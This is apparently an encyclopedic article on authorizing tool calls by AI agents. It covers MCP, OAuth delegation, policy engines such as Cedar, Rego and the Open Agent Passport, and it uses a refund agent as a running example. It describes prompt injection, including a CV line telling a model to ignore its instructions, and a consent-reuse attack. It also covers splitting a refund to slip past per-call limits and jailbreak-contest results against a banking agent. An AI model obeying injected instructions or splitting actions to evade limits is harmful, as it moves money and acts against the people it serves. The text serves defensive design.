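# Access control and authorization for AI agents that use tools and data

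## Agents, tool calls and the decision to allow them

Access control for AI agents is the part of computer security that governs which actions an agent may take, on which data, and on whose behalf. An AI agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts on other systems. It might query a database, send a message, issue a refund or change a file. Ordinary software does these things too, but its programmers decide the steps in advance. An agent gets a goal in everyday language and works out the steps as it goes, so nobody can list beforehand exactly what it will try to do.

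Much about how to restrict such a program is still unsettled. Booth, Fisher and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how to limit an agent to the privileges it needs when its actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed", and how an agent could prove its authority for a specific action. Galluzzo, a co-author, reported in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

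### Tool calls

An agent acts by making tool calls. A tool is a function that a developer has exposed to the model under a name, with a description in words and a list of the arguments it takes. A tool call is a request to run that function with particular arguments. Suppose an online shop runs a support agent that may issue refunds of up to 500 dollars each. A customer writes that a coffee machine arrived broken and asks for the 450 dollars back. The agent's model responds by producing a call. In the format of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools, the call looks like this, apart from some bookkeeping fields:

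```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund",
    "arguments": { "order": "7731", "amount": 450 }
  }
}
```

In the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification (2026), the model selects the tool, a client program sends the request, a server runs the function, and the client passes the result back to the model. The model does not access the order database or the payment system directly. It produces text that other programs turn into an action, so a check can go between the text and the action.

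*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, bases its whole analysis on the decision to allow a tool call. It counts reading data as well as writing it, so looking up the customer's order is a tool call that needs permission too. The review cites a study of public MCP repositories that found 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to act on other systems.

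### Why the agent cannot approve its own calls

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next token is, given the text so far, and the software around it picks one, usually with some randomness. The model generates tool calls in the same way. If the shop writes "never refund more than 500 dollars" into the agent's instructions, a call to refund 900 dollars becomes less likely but is still possible, and the same request can produce different calls on different days.

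The text so far also includes whatever the agent has read, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page, an email or a return form. This is called prompt injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can fully prevent this by sending the command and the typed text separately, so that the database engine never interprets the text as a command. The same fix isn't available for a language model, because it receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

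Developers can train models to give instructions priority over other text, or mark outside text as data. David C accepts that such measures make attacks harder. But an attacker can rephrase and try again, and one success is enough to move money. David C recommends putting "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards" around the model and planning for an attacker who can do anything the agent's tools can do. For the refund agent, this means that fixed code compares the amount with the limit, and no wording in a customer's message can change the comparison.

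Models may well become much harder to fool, which would weaken the argument from prompt injection, but a separate check would still be needed. The shop may have lowered the refund limit an hour ago, and the model's instructions may still contain the old one. Shops also cap the refunds of human clerks, even those they trust, because the cap limits how much of its authority the shop hands over. Surapani and colleagues assume only that models are unreliable, not malicious, so they treat a model's output as only one input to the authorization decision.

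### Principles from older systems

Authentication establishes who is making a request. Here, it confirms that the call comes from the shop's support agent rather than another program, and that the person in the chat is the customer who placed the order. Authorization determines whether the rules permit this agent to refund 450 dollars on this order now. Access control is the mechanism that expresses the rules and enforces the decision. Surapani and colleagues keep the terms apart because each maps to a different kind of failure. For example, an agent can present a valid credential and still have no right to make a particular refund.

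*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out the principles behind most such machinery. It describes a wall around each object worth protecting, with a door where a guard checks each visitor's right to enter. One of its eight design principles, least privilege, holds that every program and every user should have only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. Under this principle, the support agent would be allowed to read orders and issue modest refunds, but not to change prices or open the payroll.

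The difficulty that Booth and colleagues raised starts here, because the principle assumes that someone knows what the job is. The next customer may want a refund, a new delivery address or an explanation of the warranty. Unless the agent has broad permissions, it will be unable to help some customers.

Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object, not only the first. Saltzer and Schroeder concluded that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering an earlier answer, because the authority behind it may have changed. If the shop lowers its refund limit to 300 dollars at noon, an approval from earlier in the session must not let a 450-dollar refund through at 12:05.

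MCP has changed in a way that suits this principle. In July 2026, its maintainers removed sessions from the protocol, so each request is now self-contained (Model Context Protocol, 2026). If a server issues an identifier for something that lasts across calls, such as a shopping basket, the specification recommends checking the caller's authorization against that identifier on every call.

Under another principle, fail-safe defaults, a program may do only what the rules allow. If someone forgets to list a permission, a legitimate user is refused, and the mistake is soon noticed. If the rules listed what is forbidden instead, a forgotten prohibition would let an action through, and perhaps nobody would notice in normal use.

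A system that checks every request can still allow the wrong one when the program making the request is acting for someone else. Hardy described the classic case in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to write to its home directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permission, found it valid and let the compiler overwrite the file, destroying the billing information.

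The system had performed every check. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for which file. Screening file names in the compiler would not have worked, because some users might have good reason to write to that directory and the billing file was not the only sensitive one in it. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to use it. A user who wants output in a certain file then has to supply the permission along with the destination.

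The support agent is in the same position as the compiler, because the customer supplies the request and the shop supplies the authority to move money. If a message leads the agent to refund a stranger's order, the payment service receives a properly authenticated call from a program that has permission to make refunds. David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that programmers can repair a program like Hardy's compiler but cannot fully repair a model.

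David C also cites a rule of thumb from an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under a strict reading, the refund agent could not issue refunds, because customers cannot issue them. The agent could only request a refund, and something other than the model would have to approve it.

### From the customer's request to the payment service

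The MCP specification requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves the design to them. A common design splits Saltzer and Schroeder's guard into two parts, which standards call the policy enforcement point (PEP) and the policy decision point (PDP). The PEP intercepts the call, holds it while it requests a decision from the PDP, and then enforces that decision. The PDP makes the decision by applying the rules. This lets the shop keep its rules in one place and apply them to the refund tool, the order database and outgoing mail.

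Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale (2026), in *Authorization API 1.0*, set a standard format for the messages between the two, so that a shop can combine components from different suppliers. A request names a subject, an action and a resource, and may add a context such as the time of day. For the refund it could read:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "support-agent" },
  "action":   { "name": "refund", "properties": { "amount": 450 } },
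  "resource": { "type": "order", "id": "7731" }
}
```

The answer is true or false and can include reasons. Some products for agents add a third answer. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) tests a decision point that can allow a call, deny it, or require a human to approve it first.

With these parts in place, the refund proceeds as follows.

1. The customer types the request into the shop's chat window.
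2. The agent application, which acts as the MCP client, passes the message to the language model together with the shop's instructions and the list of tools.
3. The model proposes a call to look up the order. Once that call has passed its own check and the result has come back, the model proposes a refund of 450 dollars on order 7731.
4. The enforcement point intercepts the refund call before it reaches the tool. It takes the agent's identity from the agent's credentials, not from anything the model wrote, and sends the question to the decision point.
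5. The decision point evaluates the policy against the facts: the limit is 500 dollars, the machine cost 450, the order belongs to this customer, and nobody has refunded it yet. It returns "allow", and the system stores a record of the decision.
6. The enforcement point releases the call to the tool server, which contacts the payment service using a credential that the model never sees.
7. The payment service moves the money and returns a confirmation. The client passes this to the model, which writes a reply to the customer.

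Now suppose the machine had cost 900 dollars. The fifth step would end in a refusal or a question to a supervisor. The MCP specification recommends that clients show a model the errors a tool reports, including business-rule violations, so that the model can adjust its arguments and retry. A model given the error "over the 500-dollar limit" could reasonably propose two refunds of 450 dollars. Each would pass a rule that checks one call at a time. The decision point can stop the second refund only if the first is among the facts it receives. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which limit the combined effect of individually permitted calls, among the main unresolved gaps in the field.

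### Two meanings of evidence

People who write about these systems use "evidence" to mean two things. It can mean the facts on which a decision rests, such as the price of the machine, the owner of the order, the earlier refunds, and the current limit. It can also mean the record of the decision, including who asked, what they asked for, which version of the policy applied, and what the answer was. Shaw uses the second meaning, and the paper's "evidence chain" is a series of stored decisions.

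Facts can be missing when the decision point needs them. The system that Shaw studied keeps its running counts, such as how often an agent has called a tool and how much of its budget it has spent, in Redis, an in-memory store separate from the main database. If Redis stops, the policy, the agent's identity and the call for a 450-dollar refund are still available, but the record of what the agent has already done is missing. It may then be impossible to determine whether the refund falls within the rules.

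The record of a decision can be lost after the decision is made. In Shaw's example of the 450-dollar refund, the system allows the refund, the agent issues it, and a moment later the database crashes and loses its last few seconds of writes, including the record of the decision. The stored decisions form a hash chain, in which each record includes a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of the one before it so that later tampering can be detected. But losing the newest records doesn't change the older ones, so the shortened chain still passes verification. The refund may have been proper, but an auditor who asks on whose authority the agent made it will find no record and no sign that one is missing.

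Either failure can happen without the other. A decision point can allow a refund based on an out-of-date count and still keep a complete record of the decision. It can also decide correctly from complete facts and keep no record at all. A system needs separate measures for the two failures because missing facts can make the refund itself wrong, while a missing record leaves the shop unable to account for a refund that may have been correct.

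## Whose authority an agent acts with

A record of the 450-dollar refund helps an auditor only if it shows whose authority the agent used. Customers cannot issue refunds, so the authority must come from someone at the shop. Suppose it comes from Dana, who supervises the support desk and may read any order, issue refunds of up to 2,000 dollars, and change prices. The agent could log in as Dana, use its own account, or act on Dana's behalf under its own name, with narrower permissions than Dana's.

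### Borrowed logins, service accounts and delegation

Having the agent log in as Dana is the quickest option to set up. She pastes her password into the agent's settings, or runs the agent on her own computer under her user account. In NIST's *Back to the Future*, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo report that people commonly give agents their personal and work credentials. The agent can then do everything Dana can, including changing prices, and the payment service's log records every refund as Dana's. This undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot plausibly deny what they did. Dana could blame the agent for a refund she made herself, and the log would not show which of them made it.

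Giving the agent its own account, usually called a service account, separates its actions from Dana's. But the log records only that the agent issued a refund, not which employee it was working for. The account also needs enough permissions for everyone the agent serves. If a trainee with a 50-dollar limit asks for a 500-dollar refund, the payment service checks the agent's higher limit and pays, which makes the agent a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler.

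A service account often relies on a static API key, a fixed secret string. Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a hijacked one that holds the same key. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026), drawing on one engineer's impression rather than a survey, puts a shared service account first among the shortcuts that teams take, ahead of a long-lived user token pasted into a configuration file. An agent's own account is well suited to work that isn't done on a user's behalf, such as a nightly search for duplicate refunds.

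With delegation, the agent presents credentials that identify both itself and Dana, whose authority it uses. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, describes how to build this from existing standards. The draft requires every agent to have exactly one unique identifier, and the user's identity to reach both the authorization decision and the audit trail. The NIST post recommends much the same for companies. According to the post, delegation is harder for consumer services, because a shop has little control over a customer's own agent and may be unable to tell it from the customer if the two share a password.

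When a user delegates authority to an agent, the log may not show clearly which of them acted. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* gives the example of an agent that uses a stored user token to fetch sales data from Salesforce, where the access can look like the user's own. An auditor then has to connect the user's original consent, and the permissions it covered, with when the agent obtained the token, the agent's run and the resulting action. Auth0 sells software for this, but the problem exists with any supplier, because a log that records only the user's name omits the agent's part.

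| Arrangement | Authority the agent can use | What an auditor can reconstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's login | Everything Dana may do | Someone with Dana's login issued the refund, perhaps Dana and perhaps the agent |
| The agent's own account | Everything the shop gave the account, whoever is asking | The agent's account issued the refund, for an unknown employee |
| Delegation from Dana | The part of Dana's authority passed on for the job | The agent issued the refund on Dana's authority, provided the logs keep both names |

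### Five layers of principals

A principal is a party whose authority can be stated, limited and audited. Surapani and colleagues sort the principals behind a tool call into five layers, which look like this at the shop:

- **Layer 0, human users and data subjects:** Dana, and the customer whose order is at stake.
- **Layer 1, the operator:** the shop, which configures the agent, chooses its tools and sets its policies.
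- **Layer 2, the orchestrating agent:** the support agent, which plans the work and proposes calls.
- **Layer 3, sub-agents:** helpers that the support agent starts for part of the job, such as comparing the customer's photo of the broken machine with the order.
- **Layer 4, tool endpoints:** the order database and the payment service.

The layers describe who holds authority, which the review treats separately from where information comes from. For example, an email inbox is a tool endpoint that an agent needs permission to read, but instructions in its messages carry no authority.

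In a well-formed system, authority can only stay the same or shrink as it passes from one principal to the next. The review calls this narrowing attenuation. In set notation, let A₀ be the set of calls that Dana may make, and let Gₙ be the set that the grant at step n permits. The authority left after that step is the overlap of the two:

Aₙ = Aₙ₋₁ ∩ Gₙ

An intersection contains only what is in both sets, so Aₙ is always a subset of Aₙ₋₁. The steps for the refund are as follows.

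| Step | What the grant permits (Gₙ) | What remains (Aₙ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Dana's own authority | – | Read any order; refund up to 2,000 dollars on any order; change prices |
| 1. The shop's policy for agents | Read any order; refund up to 500 dollars on any order; rebook deliveries | Read any order; refund up to 500 dollars on any order |
| 2. The support agent's task | Read order 7731; refund up to 450 dollars on it | Read order 7731; refund up to 450 dollars on it |
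| 3. The photo-checking sub-agent | Read any order | Read order 7731 |

Step 1 excludes rebooking deliveries because Dana has no right to do it, even though the shop lets agents do it for other employees. At step 3, the support agent carelessly tries to give its sub-agent access to every order, but the sub-agent can still read only order 7731. If the customer's photo contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, the sub-agent has no authority to issue one. The rule does not limit the combined effect of several calls.

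All this assumes that something calculates the intersection and enforces it. Surapani and colleagues describe how this fails in practice when an orchestrating agent passes on only part of the task and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user. The tool then has no record of Dana's authority to include in the intersection. Likewise, if both agents use the same token, the sub-agent can issue refunds even if the design is meant to prevent it.

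### A delegated token, step by step

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a user give a program limited access to a service without sharing a password. After asking the user for approval, an authorization server issues the program an access token, a string that the program attaches to its requests. Tokens usually express permissions as scopes, short names such as `refund:create`.

Suppose the shop's refund tool runs on an MCP server and calls a separate payment service. The first five steps below follow the flow in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). The protocol requires the refund server to have a separate token for the payment service, and the exchange in step 6 is one way to meet that requirement.

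1. The agent application contacts the refund server without a token. The server refuses with status code 401 and indicates where to find the authorization server and which scope the request needs.
2. The application opens Dana's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the refund server as the target, in a field that the standard RFC 8707 defines, and includes a hash of a secret that the application has just generated.
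3. Dana logs in and agrees to the access. The authorization server sends a one-time code back to the application through the browser.
4. The application returns the code together with the secret. Only the program that started the process knows the secret, so a thief cannot use the code alone. The authorization server issues an access token for the refund server and perhaps a refresh token, which the application can later trade for new access tokens.
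5. The application attaches the access token to the refund call. The refund server checks that the token is valid and unexpired, has the right scope and names the refund server as its audience, meaning its intended recipient.
6. The refund server asks the authorization server for a token that the payment service will accept. Under RFC 8693, the token exchange standard, it submits the token it received, to show whose authority it is using, and its own credential, to show who is acting.
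7. The access tokens expire after, say, ten minutes. The application can obtain new ones until Dana or the shop revokes the grant.

The main fields of the token from step 6 might be:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "payment-service",
  "scope": "refund:create",
  "exp": 1796472600,
  "act": {
    "sub": "refund-server",
    "act": { "sub": "support-agent" }
  }
}
```

Dana is the subject, the refund server is the current actor, and the support agent is an earlier actor. The `exp` field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. An auditor can read the whole chain from this token, but RFC 8693 requires the payment service to base access decisions only on the main fields and the current actor. Any special limit on refunds started by agents therefore belongs at the refund server, which receives the request directly from the agent.

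Under RFC 8693, the authorization server's policy also determines whether the new token is narrower than the old one, so authority shrinks only if the shop configures it to. Kumar (2026) proposes a set of OAuth rules for agents that includes delegating reduced authority through token exchange. Surapani and colleagues describe an alternative, the macaroon, which is a token whose holder can add restrictions to it. The support agent could limit its token to reading order 7731 before giving it to the sub-agent, without contacting the authorization server. This works only if the order database can interpret the restriction.

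Revoking access can take longer than users expect. A server can often verify an access token by its digital signature, without contacting the authorization server. If Dana withdraws her consent at 12:01, the refresh token stops working, but an access token that expires at 12:10 may remain usable for nine minutes. Checking with the authorization server on every call removes this delay but adds traffic and another component that can fail. Kasselman and colleagues favour short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Surapani and colleagues list many occasions for withdrawing an agent's authority, including the end of a task, a change of model or prompt, and a detected injection.

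### Why a server must not pass the token on

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the refund server from skipping the exchange in step 6 and forwarding the token it received. For forwarding to work, the payment service would have to accept tokens meant for other servers. Suppose Dana's agent also uses a parcel-tracking server run by an outside firm. The firm, or a thief who broke into its systems, could use the parcel-tracking token at the payment service if that service accepted any token issued for Dana. The audience check prevents this, because that token names the parcel-tracking server.

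Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* also warns that forwarding a token can bypass controls, such as rate limits, that depend on the token's audience. The payment service's log may also attribute the request to a source other than the refund server that sent it, which makes an incident harder to investigate.

The same guidance describes an attack in which a server applies one person's consent to the wrong program. Suppose an MCP server connects many client programs to an outside service but identifies itself to that service with a single client ID. Dana approves the connection once, and the outside service stores a cookie in her browser so it doesn't have to ask again. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server and sends Dana a link. When she clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent page. The attacker receives an authorization code and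 exchanges it for access in Dana's name. To prevent this, the MCP server must keep a list of the clients each user has approved and show its own consent page for any new one.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

Authorization is optional in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol. Servers that clients reach over the web should follow the OAuth flow if they support authorization. Local servers that communicate through standard input and output should instead take credentials from their environment. A local server can run with the same privileges as the client that started it, so an agent on Dana's laptop could comply with the specification and still hold all of Dana's authority.

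If a web-based server does use the flow, most safeguards are mandatory. Clients must name the target server when requesting a token, use the hashed secret, and send the token with every request. Servers must reject tokens issued for any other server. The Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog also forbids clients from reusing credentials for one authorization server with another. Short token lifetimes are only recommended.

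The protocol also covers tasks that need more permission than the agent was granted. If the agent has permission only to read orders and attempts a refund, the server should respond with status code 403 and the missing scope. The application can then ask the authorization server for a broader token, and Dana can approve or refuse the request. The additional authority comes from Dana, so attenuation still holds. However, under the specification, clients are to request the new scope together with those they requested before, to avoid losing permissions. After a long session, the token may permit far more than the current task needs.

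### Standards work in late 2026

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues proposed a practice guide with example systems that NIST would build from commercial products. It would start with agents inside companies and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. The project is still at an early stage. According to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the page of the NIST centre in charge, the centre has published a summary of the comments and is still inviting more. It has yet to publish a project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the page's term for AI.)

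The IETF's working group on workload identity, which deals with how running programs identify themselves, adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues and by September had replaced it with its own version. According to the minutes in the IETF's *WIMSE Interim* (2026), Kasselman argued for reusing existing standards because AI is software and people tend to invent new "AI" protocols where older ones would do.

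Another working group is developing a way to connect applications across companies. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) uses token exchange to let an application get access to an outside service through the single sign-on provider that the service already trusts. Other proposals come from individual authors. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) combines several OAuth extensions to cover evidence of consent and multi-step delegation. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the workload approach to platforms that host many agents for each customer.

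All of these are drafts that may still change. OAuth 2.1, the basis of MCP's authorization rules, is also a draft. IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* lists it at version 15, dated March 2026.

### What a valid token leaves undecided

Even if every part of this works, a valid token with the scope `refund:create` allows a refund on a stranger's order as well as on order 7731. Surapani and colleagues make the same point about the scope `email.send`, which does not limit who receives the message or why it is sent. Some tokens also require the caller to prove that it holds a secret key. This makes a stolen token much less useful, but it does not show that the model chose the call for a legitimate reason.

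More detailed grants would help. The OAuth extension Rich Authorization Requests lets an application request permission for something as specific as a refund of up to 450 dollars on order 7731. But someone first has to translate "sort out this customer's complaint" into those terms, and Kasselman and colleagues leave that translation outside the scope of their draft. Like any approval given in advance, a precise grant can also go out of date, for instance if a colleague refunds the order first. So the decision point still has to determine whether this call, with these arguments, should run now.

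## How a policy turns a tool call into allow, deny or ask

The decision point needs the shop's refund rule in a form that a program can evaluate. In plain English, the rule might let the support agent refund up to $500 on an order placed by the customer in the chat, and require Dana's approval for larger refunds, up to $2,000. How much of this a program can enforce depends on the kind of rule it accepts and the facts it receives.

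### The refund rule in four permission models

| Model | What permission depends on | The refund rule |
|---|---|---|
| Role-based | The roles an administrator has given the caller | An agent with the role `support-refunds` may use the refund tool |
| Attribute-based | Properties of the caller, the action, the object and the circumstances | An agent with that role may refund up to 500 dollars on an order that nobody has refunded yet |
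| Relationship-based | Stored links between people, agents and objects | An agent may refund an order if it is serving the customer who placed it |
| Capability-based | An unforgeable permission that the caller presents | Whoever presents the permission "refund up to 450 dollars on order 7731" may do so |

Roles are easy to review, because an administrator can list everyone who holds one. But a plain role doesn't limit amounts, so the shop would need one role for trainees with a 50-dollar limit, another for the agent and a third for Dana. A policy that uses attributes can check the amount directly, provided the decision point can get each attribute from a source it can trust.

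Relationships work well for checking whose order it is. The shop stores one link from the chat session to the customer and another from the customer to order 7731, and the decision point follows them from the session to the order. It still needs an attribute to check the amount.

With capabilities, Hardy's remedy for the confused compiler, whoever issues a permission makes most of the access decision. The payment service then checks only that the permission is genuine and covers the call. The agent cannot refund a stranger's order because it holds no permission for that order. Deciding whether to issue a permission requires a different kind of rule.

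Real policies mix access control models. For example, AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* describes a clinician who may reschedule appointments only for patients in their own panel, a rule that depends on both the clinician's role and their relationship to the patient.

### Why permission to use a tool is too coarse

The simplest role rule checks only the name of the tool, and so do some agent frameworks, the software libraries that connect a model to its tools. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit control which tools an agent gets but do not check the argument values of each call by default. It cites an audit of their public code, *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026).

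The audit followed a tool call through each code base, from the model's output to the function that runs. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and run it with the model's arguments. LangChain usually checks the form of the arguments first, so a word in place of a number would fail, but neither framework checks by default whether the agent may use those values. The Stripe toolkit, which can move money, also limits the agent to a fixed list of actions and to what the account's API key permits. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplied.

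Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output requesting a change of a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker built for the study, refused the same call because the account was not on the merchant's list. Both account numbers were well-formed strings, so a type check would have accepted either one.

The audit covers defaults, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't claim a vulnerability in any of the products. A framework's developers cannot know that this shop caps refunds at 500 dollars, and a shop can add its own checks. Stripe's servers may also apply controls that the audit did not examine. The risk is that a developer who sees a short tool list and a restricted key will assume that something has checked the refund amount.

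An early version of ScopeGate tested whether the amount was above the ceiling. That test let through NaN, the special value for "not a number", because checking whether NaN is above any number returns false. The corrected version allows an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the ceiling.

### Writing the rule in Cedar or Rego

Developers can write such checks into the agent's own code, but many move them into a separate policy language. AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* explains that this lets colleagues review the rules as a separate document, developers run automated tests on them, and the shop change a limit without releasing new software.

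Cedar is an open-source policy language developed by AWS. In AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the enforcement point is a gateway in front of the agent's tools. A simplified Cedar rule for refunds looks like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"refund",
  resource == Gateway::"shop-tools"
) when {
  principal.hasTag("role") &&
  principal.getTag("role") == "support-refunds" &&
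  context.input.amount > 0 &&
  context.input.amount <= 500
};
```

The tags come from the caller's OAuth token, and `context.input` holds the tool's arguments. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the engine denies a call if any `forbid` rule matches. Otherwise, it allows the call if at least one `permit` rule matches and denies it if none does. To lower its limit to 300 dollars, the shop therefore has to edit the old rule or add a `forbid` for refunds above 300. Adding a second `permit` for refunds up to 300 dollars would not work, because the old rule would still allow a refund of 450.

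Even a short rule can differ from what its author meant. The same AWS page gives the intended refund limit as "$500 or less", but its sample rule requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule also sets no lower bound, so a negative amount would pass.

Cedar answers only allow or deny. Open Policy Agent (OPA), a general-purpose policy engine, uses a language called Rego in which a rule can return other values, including a request for approval:

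```
package shop.refund

default decision := "deny"

decision := "allow" if {
  input.order.customer == input.customer
  input.amount > 0
  input.amount <= 500
}

decision := "ask" if {
  input.order.customer == input.customer
  input.amount > 500
  input.amount <= 2000
}
```

The enforcement point builds the `input`. It should take the customer from the chat login and the order's owner from the database, because a model could put any name in either field. These facts are harder to include in the AWS service, which limits a rule's context to the tool's own arguments. Open Policy Agent's documentation shows how to test a rule on an invented request, so the shop can confirm that a 500-dollar request passes and a 501-dollar request goes to Dana before any customer is affected.

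A shop can test how a rule would affect real traffic by running it in log-only mode. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes an engine that evaluates a trial rule on every request and records the result, but enforces only the active rules. The engine also counts the requests on which the trial rule would have changed the decision. If a trial `forbid` on refunds above 300 dollars would have changed 40 decisions in a week, the shop can review those 40 refunds before activating the rule. A count of zero covers only the traffic during the trial, which may not have included an attack. The whole engine can also be set to log-only, and the gateway then blocks nothing, even under active rules.

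Both sample rules check one call at a time. In every framework tested in *Evaluating Authorization and Trust Boundaries in Agentic Orchestration Frameworks* (2026), an agent could combine individually legitimate tools to reach a sensitive file it had no permission to read. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes Dogwood, an extension of Cedar that lets a rule refer to earlier events in the session. Such a rule can cap total spending, but whether the cap holds depends on which events the rule adds up. In an example reported by InfoQ (2026), an agent starts three transfers of 2,000 dollars at once under a 5,000-dollar cap. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third. Cedar's automated reasoning tools do not support rules about history, so a policy set that includes such rules can no longer be formally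 analyzed.

### The Open Agent Passport algorithm

Uchibeke (2026) published the Open Agent Passport (OAP), an open specification for checking tool calls, in *Before the Tool Call*. The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and within what limits. A policy pack holds the rules for one kind of action. The enforcement point is a hook, which is code that the agent framework runs before each tool call.

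A simplified passport for the support agent might contain:

```json
{
  "agent_id": "support-agent",
  "status": "active",
  "assurance_level": "L2",
  "capabilities": [{ "id": "payments.refund" }],
  "limits": {
    "max_per_tx": 500,
    "supported": ["USD"],
    "codes": ["damaged", "not_delivered"],
    "approval_required": false
  }
}
```

The assurance level indicates how thoroughly someone has verified the identity of the passport's owner. L0 rests on the owner's word, L2 on a verified GitHub account, and the highest levels on government identity documents or financial records. The specification's sample refund pack requires at least L2. Its three rules deny a refund if the amount is over the limit, or if the passport does not list the currency or the reason code.

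The algorithm has 15 lines. The table follows a refund of 450 dollars and one of 900 through it, both with the reason `damaged`.

| Lines | Test | 450 dollars | 900 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Deny unless the passport is active | Continue | Continue |
| 3–4 | Deny unless the passport lists the capability that the call needs | Continue | Continue |
| 5–7 | Look up the policy pack for that capability; deny if there is none | Continue | Continue |
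| 8–9 | Deny if the passport's assurance level is below the pack's minimum | L2 is enough; continue | L2 is enough; continue |
| 10–12 | Deny if any rule in the pack matches | No rule matches; continue | 900 is over 500: **deny**, with the code `oap.limit_exceeded` |
| 13–14 | Escalate to a person if the passport requires approval | Not required; continue | Not reached |
| 15 | Allow | **Allow** | Not reached |

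The shop wanted Dana to decide on the 900-dollar refund, but the published algorithm has no rule for requesting approval. A matching rule can only deny, and the approval setting applies to the whole passport, so turning it on would also send every 20-dollar refund to Dana. At the time of the paper, the reference software did not yet support escalation.

The sample pack also has no rule about the order, so a 450-dollar refund on a stranger's order would pass. The 900-dollar refund would also pass if it were split into two. Uchibeke says a draft of the next version keeps running totals to catch this kind of splitting.

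Uchibeke states five properties for the system:

1. **Determinism:** the same call, passport and policy always produce the same decision.
2. **Completeness:** every valid set of inputs produces a decision.
3. **Fail-closed:** the decision is deny if the passport is invalid, expired or suspended, or if the policy is unavailable.
4. **Non-bypassability:** a tool call cannot run unless the decision is allow.
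5. **Auditability:** every decision produces a signed log entry.

The first three properties follow from the algorithm, assuming the software implements it correctly. The fourth depends on the agent framework running the hook before every call, which Uchibeke lists as an assumption. The fifth covers the signing of the log entry, which the reference system writes only after returning the answer. None of the five concerns whether the rules are right, so an algorithm that allowed every refund on a stranger's order could have all of them.

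Over 1,000 requests to the hosted service, the median decision took 53 milliseconds, and 99 percent took less than about 77. These times exclude network time between the shop and the service. Evaluating the policy took about 15 milliseconds, and fetching the passport and signing the decision took most of the rest. A local version was slower, with a median of 174 milliseconds, because it had to start a separate Python process.

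### What the attack tests measured

Uchibeke founded APort Technologies, which develops the reference software, and tested the software in a public contest. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make transfers, and anyone who beat the hardest of five tiers would win 5,000 dollars. By March 2026, the contest had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. In the easiest tier, where the passport allowed payments to anyone, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6 percent) succeeded, while none of the 879 attempts in the hardest tier did.

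Both tiers ran the passport check, so comparing them does not show the effect of adding one. In the easiest tier, the check allowed 581 of the 586 requests it received because its policy permitted them. The 74.6 percent is roughly the share of attempts in which participants got the model to request a payment that the rules permitted. The hardest tier's passport granted no payment capability, so lines 3 and 4 of the algorithm would also have refused a legitimate payment. The difference between the tiers' policy decisions therefore came entirely from their rules. Participants also chose their own tiers, and those who tried the hardest one included more people who persisted through long conversations.

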